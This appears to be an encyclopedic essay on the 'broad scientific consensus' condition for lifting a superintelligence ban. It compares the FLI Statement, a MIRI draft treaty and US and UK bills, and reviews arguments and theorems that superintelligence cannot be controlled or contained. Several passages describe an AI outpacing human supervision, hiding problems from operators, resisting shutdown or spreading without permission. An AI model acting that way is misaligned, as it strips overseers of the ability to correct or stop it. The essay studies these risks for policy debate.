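# Broad scientific consensus on safety as a condition for lifting a ban on superintelligence

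## What the consensus condition says and how bans are written

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Many leading AI companies say they aim to build it in the coming decade. Critics fear that people could not control such a system, and that the consequences might range from mass unemployment to human extinction. A growing number of critics want governments to ban its development. Many of those who want a ban also hope that someone will one day learn to build superintelligence safely, so they need to say what should happen before a government lifts the ban.

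The best-known version of the consensus condition comes from the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from new technology. The one-sentence statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" the world meets two requirements. There must be "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", which is the consensus condition. Separately, there must be "strong public buy-in".

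Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the institute's launch announcement, named the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among the signatories, along with five Nobel laureates, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the former Irish president Mary Robinson. Steve Bannon signed, and so did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. (The institute's website now dates the announcement to March 2026, but Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the launch on the day.)

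The Future of Life Institute says signatures passed 15,000 on the first day. The counter on the Statement's website showed 71,390 in late July 2026, including 5,000 from the same petition run by another campaign group, Ekō. The Institute's list of open letters showed 134,015 in June 2026, apparently for the same text. Growth cannot explain the gap, since the larger figure is older. The lower figure is safer to use because it appears beside the sentence that people signed.

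The Statement makes lifting its ban depend on a condition, whereas an earlier appeal specified a length of time. In March 2023 the institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading model, for at least six months. A pause defined by time can end even if nobody has learned anything. Both texts appear in the findings of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026, so the Statement's wording is already in a legislative document.

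### Reading the clause

"Not lifted before" makes consensus a necessary condition for ending the ban, but not a sufficient one. Even with consensus, a government could keep the ban because voters object or because a rival state refuses inspections. Signatories differ on how long they expect this condition to keep the ban in place. In Hardin's announcement, Russell called the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said in the same document that experts "want to ban it". The actor Stephen Fry described superintelligence as a power that humans, by definition, could neither understand nor control, which would mean the condition could never be met.

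In the phrase "it will be done", "it" means the development of superintelligence, so the experts have to agree on a forecast that whoever builds superintelligence will build it safely. This is a stronger condition than agreeing that a safe method exists. Suppose that nearly every specialist accepts some method as sound, and that ten developers start work after the ban ends, each with a 95% chance of applying the method properly. If those chances are independent, the probability that all ten do so is about 60%. The specialists could be unanimous about the method and still be unable to predict that developers will use it. The forecast depends on competition between firms, inspection, secrecy, and the behaviour of states, and experts on neural networks have no special authority on most of these.

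Paraphrases of the Statement's condition tend to leave out its forecast. Hardin's opening paragraph describes a prohibition until the technology "is reliably safe and controllable", which also omits expert agreement. In the poll that the institute released with the Statement, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it "is safe and controllable". This wording includes expert agreement, but about a finished product. Bloomberg Law wrote of a ban until the technology "can be deployed safely", which concerns whether safe use is possible.

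The literal reading of "will be done safely" fits the rest of the Statement better than reading it as "can be done safely". The drafters may not have weighed the tense, since a one-sentence petition is not a statute and "will" can be loose English for "can". But the preamble objects to "a rush to superintelligence", which is a complaint about how companies behave, and publishing a sound method would not stop a rush. The literal reading is also less demanding if a government lifts the ban only in part. If a regulator licensed a single supervised project, for example, the experts would have only one builder to judge.

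"Safely" and "controllably" are separate tests, and a system could pass one and fail the other. A superintelligence that looks after people well but that nobody can switch off may do no harm, yet it fails on controllability, which means the lasting ability of people to correct, restrict or shut down a system. A superintelligence that obeys every instruction is controllable, but it would not be safe in the hands of a government that wants a new plague. Both systems might count as aligned, in the sense that they pursue the goals their designers or users intend, so a consensus about alignment alone would not satisfy the clause.

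It is also unclear what "safely" covers. The Statement's preamble lists economic obsolescence, loss of civil liberties and dignity, national security risks and extinction. If safety covers all of these, the experts whose agreement counts should include economists and lawyers, but a much narrower group would do if it covers only extinction and loss of control. At the launch, Bengio asked for systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people, whether through misalignment or malicious use", a standard few existing technologies would meet. Regulators more often use a risk threshold, which is a maximum probability of a specified harm, but the clause doesn't include one.

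The Statement does not define "broad" or "scientific". It gives no percentage, no list of disciplines, no rule on whether company researchers count and no indication of who would do the counting. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) uses a similar phrase, "a broad consensus in the field", for the view that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat. Its evidence includes a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents put at least a 10% chance on an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans on all tasks. That may be enough to call a threat significant, but almost nobody who signed the Statement would be satisfied if only 38% of experts were confident of safety.

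### Assessing, certifying and deciding

Even with every term defined, the clause would describe a state of opinion without giving a procedure for acting on it. Three separate acts lie between that state of opinion and the end of a ban, and different bodies could perform them. An assessment reports what the evidence shows and how sure experts are. It can report that most specialists expect a method to work, with moderate confidence, without giving a verdict. A certification is an authorised body's formal yes-or-no finding on whether something meets a standard set in advance. The decision to lift the ban belongs to whoever holds the legal power, normally a legislature or the parties to a treaty. That decision includes questions no scientist can certify, such as how much risk to accept for how much benefit.

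If a panel reports that 85% of its members expect safe development, its assessment is complete. A certifying body would still need to know whether 85% counts as broad, and no one has defined that. A parliament might then refuse to lift the ban despite a favourable certificate, or lift it despite an unfavourable one. The Statement's supporters have most reason to fear the second case, which only a law could make difficult.

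### How the proposals end

Drafters who have tried to turn a ban into law have had to decide whether to include terms for ending it. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that regards superintelligence built with present methods as an extinction risk, cite the Statement and offer a draft treaty to show what such a prohibition could look like in practice. In the United States, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill on 23 September 2026, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that day. Sanders and Casar summarise the bill in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The campaign group ControlAI has published a text for the United Kingdom, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*.

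| Proposal | Stated end of the ban | Who could end it | Part for expert agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement (Future of Life Institute) | Not before consensus and public buy-in | Not specified | Necessary condition |
| Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | None; unlimited duration | Executive Council, by unanimity | One possible condition, outside the treaty's articles |
| US bill (Sanders and Casar) | None; sponsors call it permanent | Congress, by repeal | Advisory board, with no stated role in ending the ban |
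| UK bill (ControlAI) | None | Parliament, by repeal | None on lifting |

The draft treaty is closest in spirit to the Statement. It would ban training runs above a set amount of computation (10^24 operations), restrict research that leads towards superintelligence and subject large clusters of AI chips to inspection, potentially for decades. Under Article XV, the treaty has no end date. Article XIV lets the Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, amend the text by consensus, and requires a review conference of all parties every three years. "Consensus" here means that no member government objects, and scientists have no part in it.

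Scher and colleagues discuss lifting the ban in the body of the paper but leave the details open to debate. Their possible conditions are an alignment research field with a years-long record of success, an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored development project that proceeds with due caution. World leaders might add requirements on unemployment or the concentration of power. Unlike the Statement, the list separates whether the method works, which the consensus covers, from how people will behave, which the monitored project covers. None of these conditions is in the articles, so the United States and China could agree to end the ban for any reason. Either could also leave on 12 months' notice if it first gave up or disabled its large chip clusters, but it would still be exposed to sabotage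 or even military strikes if it then pursued superintelligence.

The draft's closest provision to certification covers systems short of superintelligence. The head of the treaty's technical body could authorise training above the limit for activities they deem safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, unless a Council member vetoed it.

The American bill would "permanently ban" superintelligence but only "temporarily pause" advanced AI development, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release of 3 September 2026 from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The pause would last until a new cabinet-level agency had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reports that companies would then need federal approval before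 deploying advanced systems. The bill therefore has an expert advisory board as assessor and the agency as certifier, but the approvals cover only systems that fall short of superintelligence. The agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, according to the summary by Sanders and Casar.

"Permanently" in a statute means until Congress repeals it, and a later majority could do that without consulting scientists. The sponsors' definition covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, whereas the Statement describes systems well beyond every human at nearly everything. The permanent ban could therefore cover a model that isn't superintelligent in the Statement's sense.

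The bill's prospects are poor for now. It was still in committee in early November 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. By early December, Sanders intended to revive it when the new Congress convenes in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

None of the 42 sections in ControlAI's bill provides for the prohibition to expire or to be reviewed or lifted. Ministers would, however, have to review the register of computing suppliers every 12 months and their assessment of the required precautions at least every six, and an emergency order to a company would lapse after six months unless the minister renewed it. A developer charged with intentionally developing superintelligence, which carries up to life imprisonment, could not argue in defence that the work followed a safety code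 or aimed at some benefit. The bill would also require the government to seek a worldwide prohibition, but does not mention how that should end.

The bill's definition may let some systems escape the ban without its being lifted, though. It covers an AI system that can seriously damage British security because of its capabilities to neutralise or circumvent the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. A system that those authorities could demonstrably control might not meet the definition, so proof of controllability could put it outside the ban. Courts might not accept that reading. The bill also outlaws "precursor" work, including automated AI research, so it would probably apply to developers long before they had such proof.

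Sanders's earlier data-centre bill is the one that quotes the Statement. The findings in the U.S. Senate text, which give reasons and impose no duties, attribute the clause to Hinton, Bengio and other technology leaders. The operative section would halt the building and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes laws that meet a list of demands. The list includes federal approval of AI products before release, measures against job losses and no increase in consumers' electricity bills, but not scientific consensus. Even after Congress passes those laws, the moratorium would continue until one of them "expressly terminates" it.

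## The case for making scientific consensus the test

None of the current bills or draft treaties makes scientists' agreement a legal condition for ending a ban, so the case for one rests on what the Statement's supporters have argued in public. The most eminent scientists among them have written little about the clause. Hardin quotes a few sentences each from Bengio and Russell and none from Hinton. Tegmark defended it at length in a podcast debate that Shapira published as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Ball, a former White House adviser, helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explained why he signed in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. In Britain, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a former Labour minister, opened a House of Lords debate on a moratorium in January 2026 (Hansard 2026). He returned to the subject the next month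 in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*.

Supporters disagree about how much certainty to ask for. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can prove a superintelligence safe, and wants a strong case that the risk is very low, though not zero. Tegmark would accept harms that independent experts judge small enough. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, who now leads the Future of Life Institute, calls for licences that force companies to "guarantee" safety and control before development and again before release.

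Ball had said he would have kept quiet if the Statement had simply opposed superintelligence forever. The "until proven safe" clause worried him because he could not see how research would proceed under it. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a signatory who used to work at OpenAI, because he had taken the clause as a concession to people like Ball.

### Who has to prove what

Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, told a U.S. Senate forum that "the onus should be on developers" to demonstrate safety rigorously to regulators before release, as it is for nuclear power, aviation and medicines. The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, because the project can then go ahead if critics have to prove that the system would be catastrophic, but not if the developer has to prove that it is safe.

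*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), a paper on structured safety arguments, describes two roles for the claim that building a system would cause catastrophe. Critics may have to establish the claim themselves, or they may raise it as an objection to a developer's claim that the system is safe enough. The second is much easier for critics, because they need only raise a serious doubt that the developer cannot answer.

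Russell's comment at the Statement's launch gives a reason to put the burden on developers. He called superintelligence a technology that, "according to its developers", has a significant chance of causing human extinction. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as signatories of the 2023 statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A company whose leader has publicly acknowledged this risk is poorly placed to object when a government asks how the company will avoid it.

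Ball prefers the usual American order, in which companies release a technology, courts deal with the harms and standards follow from experience. Tegmark thinks this worked well for fire and cars but fails once a technology is so powerful that even one mistake is too many. He said society does not let him do new plutonium research in his MIT laboratory, however careful he promises to be. Ball conceded that lawsuits cannot cover damages larger than a company's balance sheet. He disagrees with Tegmark mainly about the odds, and put the chance of AI taking over the world and killing large numbers of people at roughly 0.01%.

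A 0.01% chance of killing everyone on Earth still amounts to an expected toll of about 800,000 people. Lord Strasburger said in the Lords debate that even a 1% risk would be unthinkable in aviation or the nuclear industry. Ball could answer that a ban also has victims, such as people who die of diseases that advanced AI would have cured. That argument affects how much risk is acceptable, but the developer must still show that the risk is below that level.

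The comparison with licensing is weaker on procedure. A drug company tests the actual drug on small groups before selling it, and a failed trial harms few people. An aircraft maker, as Ball pointed out, shows that turbine blades and many other parts meet detailed standards, which engineers wrote after long experience, but it never proves that the plane won't crash. This approach is hard to copy for AI, partly for a reason Russell gave in his testimony. Engineers used to build AI systems from components they understood, much as they build aircraft, but training now adjusts billions or trillions of numbers inside a network whose workings nobody can read. And because the Statement would ban development as well as release, a developer would have to show that a system is safe before being allowed to build it.

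There is a precedent for judging a first-of-a-kind technology in advance, though it comes from a weapons programme. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who signed the Statement, recalls it in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a 2026 commentary for a London defence think tank. Before the first nuclear test, in 1945, some of the scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They had no earlier bomb to examine, so they calculated from known physics, found the reaction extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. Browne's point is that AI researchers have no such calculation to offer. The demand for proof in advance is therefore a reasonable one, but meeting it probably requires a theory of how these systems behave, and that theory does not exist. (The scientists in 1945 were also judging their own project in secret, which is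 not how the Statement's supporters would like it done.)

None of this yet requires consensus. A drug regulator can approve a medicine on its own staff's judgement while some specialists object. Tegmark told Ball that he wanted independent experts with no money at stake to review each company's evidence, and that he would be happy to start with one light requirement, a quantitative case that a system will not overthrow the U.S. government. Ball said that this was a licensing regime rather than a ban, and he was largely right. Ball also said that he would not support a law making the Supreme Court vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, but that it would not worry him much. A requirement that scientists generally agree, and not just that a regulator approves, needs a further argument.

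### What disagreement reveals

One argument is that regulators can rely on their own judgement only when a field has settled on how to test for safety. Superintelligence has no agreed test, so regulators have to rely on the agreement of the wider profession instead. In spring 2026 Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and signed the Statement, told a Capitol Hill panel convened by Sanders that there was still no scientific evidence of a practical way to keep superintelligence safe (transcribed in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*). Tegmark has asked anyone with a better idea for controlling superintelligence to publish it so that others can scrutinise it. If someone had a working method, sceptics could try to break it, fail, and mostly be persuaded. When competent people have studied the proposed methods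 and still disagree, the most likely explanation is that none of the methods is good enough.

Disagreement among experts is stronger evidence that the safety problem is unsolved if a real solution would reliably persuade them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the problem has been solved, and that a real solution would win broad agreement 80% of the time and a false one 5% of the time. If experts remain divided, the chance that the problem is solved drops to about 17%. But if real solutions win agreement only 30% of the time, because companies keep methods secret or researchers cling to old positions, the chance drops only to about 42%.

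Experts also disagree about when and how anyone will build superintelligence, but only their disagreement about control bears on the clause. Lord Tarassenko, an engineer, told the Lords that experts hold a wide variety of views on how soon superintelligence will arrive. Hinton thinks it is close, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks it is a long way off and that nobody will build it from language models. The two could still agree completely on whether a particular method of control works.

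Disagreement may also reflect ignorance more than danger. Ball's estimate is 0.01%, while Tegmark puts the chance of losing control at more than 90% if governments impose no regulation. They were not estimating quite the same event, but so wide a gap suggests that neither has much evidence to go on. The worry about the atmosphere in 1945 was also sincere, and the danger turned out to be negligible. Disagreement within the profession is therefore poor evidence that superintelligence would be catastrophic.

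If developers bear the burden of proof, supporters of the consensus test don't need to show that scientific disagreement is evidence of danger, because not knowing whether superintelligence is safe is enough to keep the ban in place. The argument from disagreement also gives legislators a practical test. They cannot check a proof about neural networks themselves, but they can find out whether the people who tried to refute it have given up.

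### The most optimistic developer

Without a shared test, each developer decides for itself when its system is safe enough. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why this goes wrong even when everyone means well. In its model, several agents can each take an action that would affect everyone. The action is harmful, but each agent estimates its value with some random error. The action happens if even one agent overestimates its value enough, so the agent with the highest estimate decides for the whole group. This problem is called the unilateralist's curse. If each of N agents has an independent chance p of wrongly approving, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

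Suppose that five developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging an unsafe system to be safe. The chance that at least one makes this mistake and proceeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With ten developers, it is about 65%. The risk is this high even if no developer is reckless or greedy. Commercial pressure would raise it, and Hunt argues that each company already feels compelled to speed up because its rivals are doing so.

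Shared decisions can sharply reduce the risk. The table covers the same five judges, assuming each also has a 10% chance of wrongly calling a safe system unsafe.

| Rule for going ahead | Chance that an unsafe system goes ahead | Chance that a safe system is held back |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five may decide | 41% | 0.001% |
| One chosen judge decides | 10% | 10% |
| At least three must approve | 0.9% | 0.9% |
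| At least four must approve | 0.05% | 8% |
| All five must approve | 0.001% | 41% |

Bostrom and colleagues note that even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest member of the group decide, removes the bias towards action. The curse by itself is therefore an argument for one decision instead of five, which a single regulator could make. The case for consulting many people comes from the lower rows of the table, where they correct one another's mistakes. Bostrom and colleagues also worry that a vote among only those able to act would favour the optimists, since people who thought the project was a bad idea may never have acquired the means to carry it out. For AI, this is a good reason to ask scientists generally and not only the companies building the systems.

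The last row shows the curse in reverse. When anyone can veto, the most pessimistic judge decides, and a safe system is as likely to be blocked as an unsafe one was to be released. The word "broad" in the Statement presumably rules out a veto for a lone dissenter, which would avoid this problem.

The figures also assume that the judges make their mistakes independently. AI developers read the same papers, hire from one another and use similar methods, so they might all overlook the same flaw. If the judges always made the same mistakes, every percentage in the table would be 10% and consensus would do no better than one person's opinion. Their errors probably overlap in part, so the 41% is too high for five similar companies, and the tiny percentages are too low for five similar experts.

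Bostrom and colleagues admit that history gives their principle of conformity uncertain support, because mavericks acting against the opinion of their peers have often done good. The forum essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* starts from this concession. The objection is fair against a general rule of conformity, but it has less force against a rule for one technology whose worst outcome would leave nobody to benefit from the next maverick. The narrower rule also has an encouraging precedent. In mid-1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could resolve their safety concerns together. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, which produced broad agreement on how to proceed. The scientists could lift it so soon partly because those who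 had to agree were also doing the research, and were not being asked to judge a rival's product.

### A finding that rivals could share

A national ban leaves the unilateralist's curse in place between countries, because the most optimistic government can still go ahead. Bostrom and colleagues make this point about national laws in general. Supporters reply that rival states have a common interest here. Browne argues that no state gains from a technology that nobody can control, and Tegmark argues that the Chinese Communist Party would never permit a system that might overthrow it. If so, Washington and Beijing have less need to trust each other's assurances, since both can consult the same evidence. Zeng told the Sanders panel that this requires scientists who speak regardless of who benefits.

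*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint with two Future of Life Institute staff among its seven authors, models two states that can either race or pause, and gives racing a 15% chance of catastrophe. Each state's choice depends on how bad it believes losing control would be compared with the prize for winning. If both think it would be bad enough, both pause out of self-interest. If both fear it less than a rival's victory, both race, and the temptation to race is strongest when they are nearly level. In between, each would pause if it could be sure that the other would.

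In this model, a scientific finding that both governments believed could turn a race into a pause by convincing both at once that losing control would be worse than they had thought. It would not help a state that already wants to pause but suspects its rival of cheating, because detecting a secret project requires inspectors rather than scientific agreement about safety. Lord Markham, a Conservative, told the Lords that he worried more about North Korea or al-Qaeda getting there first under a one-sided moratorium, and a scientific finding would not address that worry.

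Hunt's precedents, a 1980s nuclear treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, show that hostile states can make agreements in bad times. But the parties to those treaties were not waiting for scientists to settle whether the weapons were dangerous. Russell's example of the agreement to phase out CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a closer precedent because governments acted on a scientific finding.

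Rival countries can both accept that nobody can control superintelligence without either losing an advantage, but they would find it harder to agree that it had become safe. Once scientists announce that one method works, the country closest to using it has strong reason to agree, while the country behind has strong reason to dispute the evidence or to ask for details of the method that the leader wants to keep secret. The condition for lifting the ban depends on a finding of safety, so the argument supports keeping a ban better than it supports the proposed way of ending one.

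The reaction to the Sanders panel suggests that even the easier kind will be contested. Pekingnology reports that Fox News described Sanders as facing scrutiny for "cozying up to" Chinese officials, and that a Washington Post editorial called his idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, as Aguirre noted, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, a day after a UN-backed scientific panel had warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling".

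## The case that no superintelligence could ever be certified as controllable

Rival governments would struggle to agree that someone had learned to control a superintelligence. Some researchers think nobody will ever learn to do so. If they are right, no honest panel could certify that a superintelligence was controllable. The Statement's condition for lifting the ban could then never be met, and the ban would in effect be permanent.

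The consensus condition does not depend on the claim that no superintelligence could ever be certified as controllable. Developers bear the burden of proof, so uncertainty alone keeps the ban in place. The claim matters to people who want to make the ban permanent. They need to show either that control is impossible or that experts who declared a superintelligence controllable would probably be mistaken.

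### Control over something smarter

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, takes the most sweeping position. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he argues that people cannot stay safely in control of an intelligence superior to their own. The best outcome he expects is "Safer AI", which he considers inadequate because the danger is extinction.

Yampolskiy's central argument uses the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under what he calls explicit control, the car stops in the middle of the highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe spot. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a restroom and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without instruction because exercise would do them good. People who keep control can give foolish or murderous orders,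 so their control is not safe, and a machine that overrules them might be safe but would leave them without control. The Statement asks for both safety and control, so if he is right, no engineering could satisfy it.

But people reasonably call airliners both safe and under human control, even though a pilot can deliberately crash one. Yampolskiy's dilemma would imply that those people are wrong. A superintelligence that obeyed most orders, refused a short list of catastrophic ones and always allowed its overseers to shut it down would be a similar compromise between safety and control. The dilemma doesn't show that engineers could never build one.

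Yampolskiy also studies only the hardest case, a superintelligence that repeatedly rewrites itself to become more capable. He reasons correctly that anyone who solved this case could handle the easier ones, but a proof that it is unsolvable would not show that the easier ones are unsolvable too. To bridge this gap, he predicts that advancing technology will eventually force people to face the hardest case, but a ban that stayed in force for self-rewriting systems would aim to prevent that.

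Aguirre's institute launched the Statement, including its exit clause. Less than a month later, Aguirre (2025) argued in *Control Inversion* that meaningful control of superintelligence is "essentially unattainable". He defines meaningful control as people's ability to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter *Import AI 435* that the paper "gestures at some of the hardest parts of AI safety".

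Aguirre argues that control is a contest, and that people would lose it to an opponent that thinks faster and plans better. Even if the system's goals matched people's, he says, the gap in speed and complexity would make human control meaningless. He compares people to a chief executive whose company runs fifty times faster than she does. A year of the company's business passes in about a week of her time, so any report she reads is badly out of date.

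The analogy is more convincing about supervision than about shutdown. The slow executive could still close the company, unless its staff had spent the intervening months making that impossible. Controllability in the ordinary sense may not require all five of Aguirre's properties, since a nurse can switch off a machine she doesn't understand. But she has to notice that something is wrong, and a superintelligence could probably hide a problem from its operators.

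Aguirre's remaining argument concerns circumstances in which companies race each other, customers want to delegate more decisions, and AI systems might spread without permission. A ban would stop much of the racing while it lasted, so the argument is a better reason to have a ban than to think it can never end. It still counts against a forecast that superintelligence "will be" built safely, because the race could restart as soon as the ban ended.

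### A detector that would solve the halting problem

Mathematical results seem to offer a firmer argument. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), which the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published in 2021, contains the best known of these. It builds on the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program will finish or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general procedure can answer this question for every program and every input.

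1. Suppose someone has written a perfect harm detector. Given any program and any input, it always finishes and correctly reports whether running that program on that input would harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which first runs T on I in isolation, where it cannot affect anyone, and then does something that harms people.
3. HaltHarm reaches the harmful step only if T finishes. If T runs forever, HaltHarm harms nobody.
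4. Give HaltHarm to the detector. It will report harm if T finishes and no harm if T does not.
5. The detector would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I. Turing proved that nothing can do this, so the perfect detector cannot exist.

For example, T could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop when it finds one. Mathematicians have not settled whether such a number exists in more than 250 years of trying, and the harm detector would have to answer that question as a by-product.

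Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from detectors to superintelligence. They call a machine containable if some control strategy blocks it when there is reason to predict harm and otherwise lets it act. They assume that a superintelligence could simulate any program and has at least one harmful action available. A perfect controller would then need a perfect harm detector, which is impossible.

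The proof is sound, but the definition is very strict because it allows no false alarms. A crude detector that blocked every program containing the harmful step would make HaltHarm completely safe. Its only mistakes would be blocking versions in which T runs forever, which would be no loss. A regulator could use a detector that sometimes blocks harmless systems, as long as it also lets some useful ones through. The theorem does not show that such a detector is impossible.

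### A proof about one program

The theorem also concerns a method that works on every possible program, whereas a certifying body would have to judge only one. It is easy to prove that a program which prints "hello" and stops will stop, even though no method can decide whether any given program will. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) develop this reply in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They agree that nobody can check the alignment of an arbitrary AI, but argue that engineers can build any number of systems with a proven property by starting from components that have it and combining them only in ways that preserve it.

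Their simplest design adds a judge, a program that checks each output before it leaves the system. If the judge rejects an output, the system replaces it with a harmless one that the judge accepts. As long as the neural network and the judge always finish their calculations, every output meets the judge's standard, even if no one understands how the network works.

This moves the difficulty to the judge. For a system that designs medicines, the judge would need to predict whether a new molecule will hurt patients ten years later. Melo and colleagues admit that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty. They also warn that the guarantee can fail when an AI agent runs in a loop, because the judge checks single outputs and a series of acceptable steps may add up to an unacceptable result. They propose a built-in limit that forces the agent to stop, which would reduce what it can do.

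Real computers have limited memory, so in theory someone could determine whether a system is controllable by testing every possible input. In practice there are too many inputs to test. A 40-character prompt, at eight bits per character, has about 10^96 possible versions, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the appeal to specially designed programs. They answered that formal verification, the mathematical checking of software, works only for highly restricted programs such as those that schedule trains, while a superintelligence useful against epidemics or poverty would take in the state of the whole world. This is a serious objection, but it rests on their judgement about how far verification can go, which Turing's theorem doesn't settle. Researchers are trying to extend verification further.

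### A theorem about trust

A newer result seems to bear directly on certification, because it brings in the people who rely on a system. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, consider systems that answer a problem or abstain. They define three properties:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, although it may abstain. They note that this is sometimes close to safety.
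- A group of people trusts a system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate, for whatever reason.
- A system has human-level reasoning if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

They prove that no system can have all three. In the simplest version of the proof, an AI called A checks whether programs always finish. Someone writes a program G that runs A on G's own code. If A answers that G finishes, G runs forever, and otherwise G stops at once. An accurate A never answers that G finishes, because that answer would be wrong, so G stops. Anyone who trusts A can therefore prove that G stops, but A can never give that answer. Retraining A to handle G doesn't help, because someone can write a new G for the new A.

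Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar result for an AI that checks whether programs enter "harmful" states. Letting the AI give probabilities does not help either. They prove that a system whose estimates are always within 25 percentage points of the truth must still abstain on some program that people can prove has at least a 99% chance of finishing.

Although a certificate is a formal reason for trust, the theorem does not necessarily rule out certifying a superintelligence. The Statement's superintelligence only has to outperform people on *essentially* all cognitive tasks, so it could still fail on a contrived puzzle about itself. People have the same weakness. Suppose a program asks Alice whether it will stop and then does the opposite of what she predicts. Alice cannot answer correctly. Bob can, without being more intelligent than Alice, because he knows that she never makes a false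 prediction and can work out that she will abstain and what the program will then do.

Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their results describe the worst case and that a system might still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They add that self-referential puzzles may be less far-fetched for general-purpose systems. But accuracy is different from controllability, since a system could make occasional arithmetic mistakes and still shut down whenever told to. The theorem therefore supports a permanent ban less strongly than the halting argument does, although its vocabulary is more relevant.

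### Guarantees and small risks

The mathematical results rule out certain guarantees, but most engineering does without them. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone won't start a chain of events that launches nuclear missiles. People sensibly use their phones anyway. The researchers doubt that this "practical safety" extends to superintelligence, but they acknowledge that computability theory cannot settle the question.

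Yampolskiy answers that safety cannot be partial when the danger is extinction. This makes more sense as a point about repetition than as a literal rule, which would forbid nearly everything because almost any activity carries some minute risk of catastrophe. Small risks add up over many rewrites, just as they do over many developers. If a system rewrites itself a thousand times, with an independent 0.01% chance each time that humans lose control of it, the total chance is about 9.5%. To keep the total at 0.01%, each rewrite would need to be about a thousand times safer.

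But the total risk can stay below a fixed limit. If it started at 0.01% and each rewrite added half as much risk as the one before, the total would never exceed 0.02%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, allows for this when he describes what a proof of impossibility would have to show. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, he says it might establish that an AI cannot rewrite itself with "knowable stability" and a "bounded low cumulative failure probability". Neither Alfonseca and colleagues nor Panigrahy and Sharan prove such a result.

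Showing that a risk is bounded is still very hard. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* describes a "massive increase in rigour and evidence" from everyday reliability to the reliability of aviation.

### Impossible in principle, or with present methods

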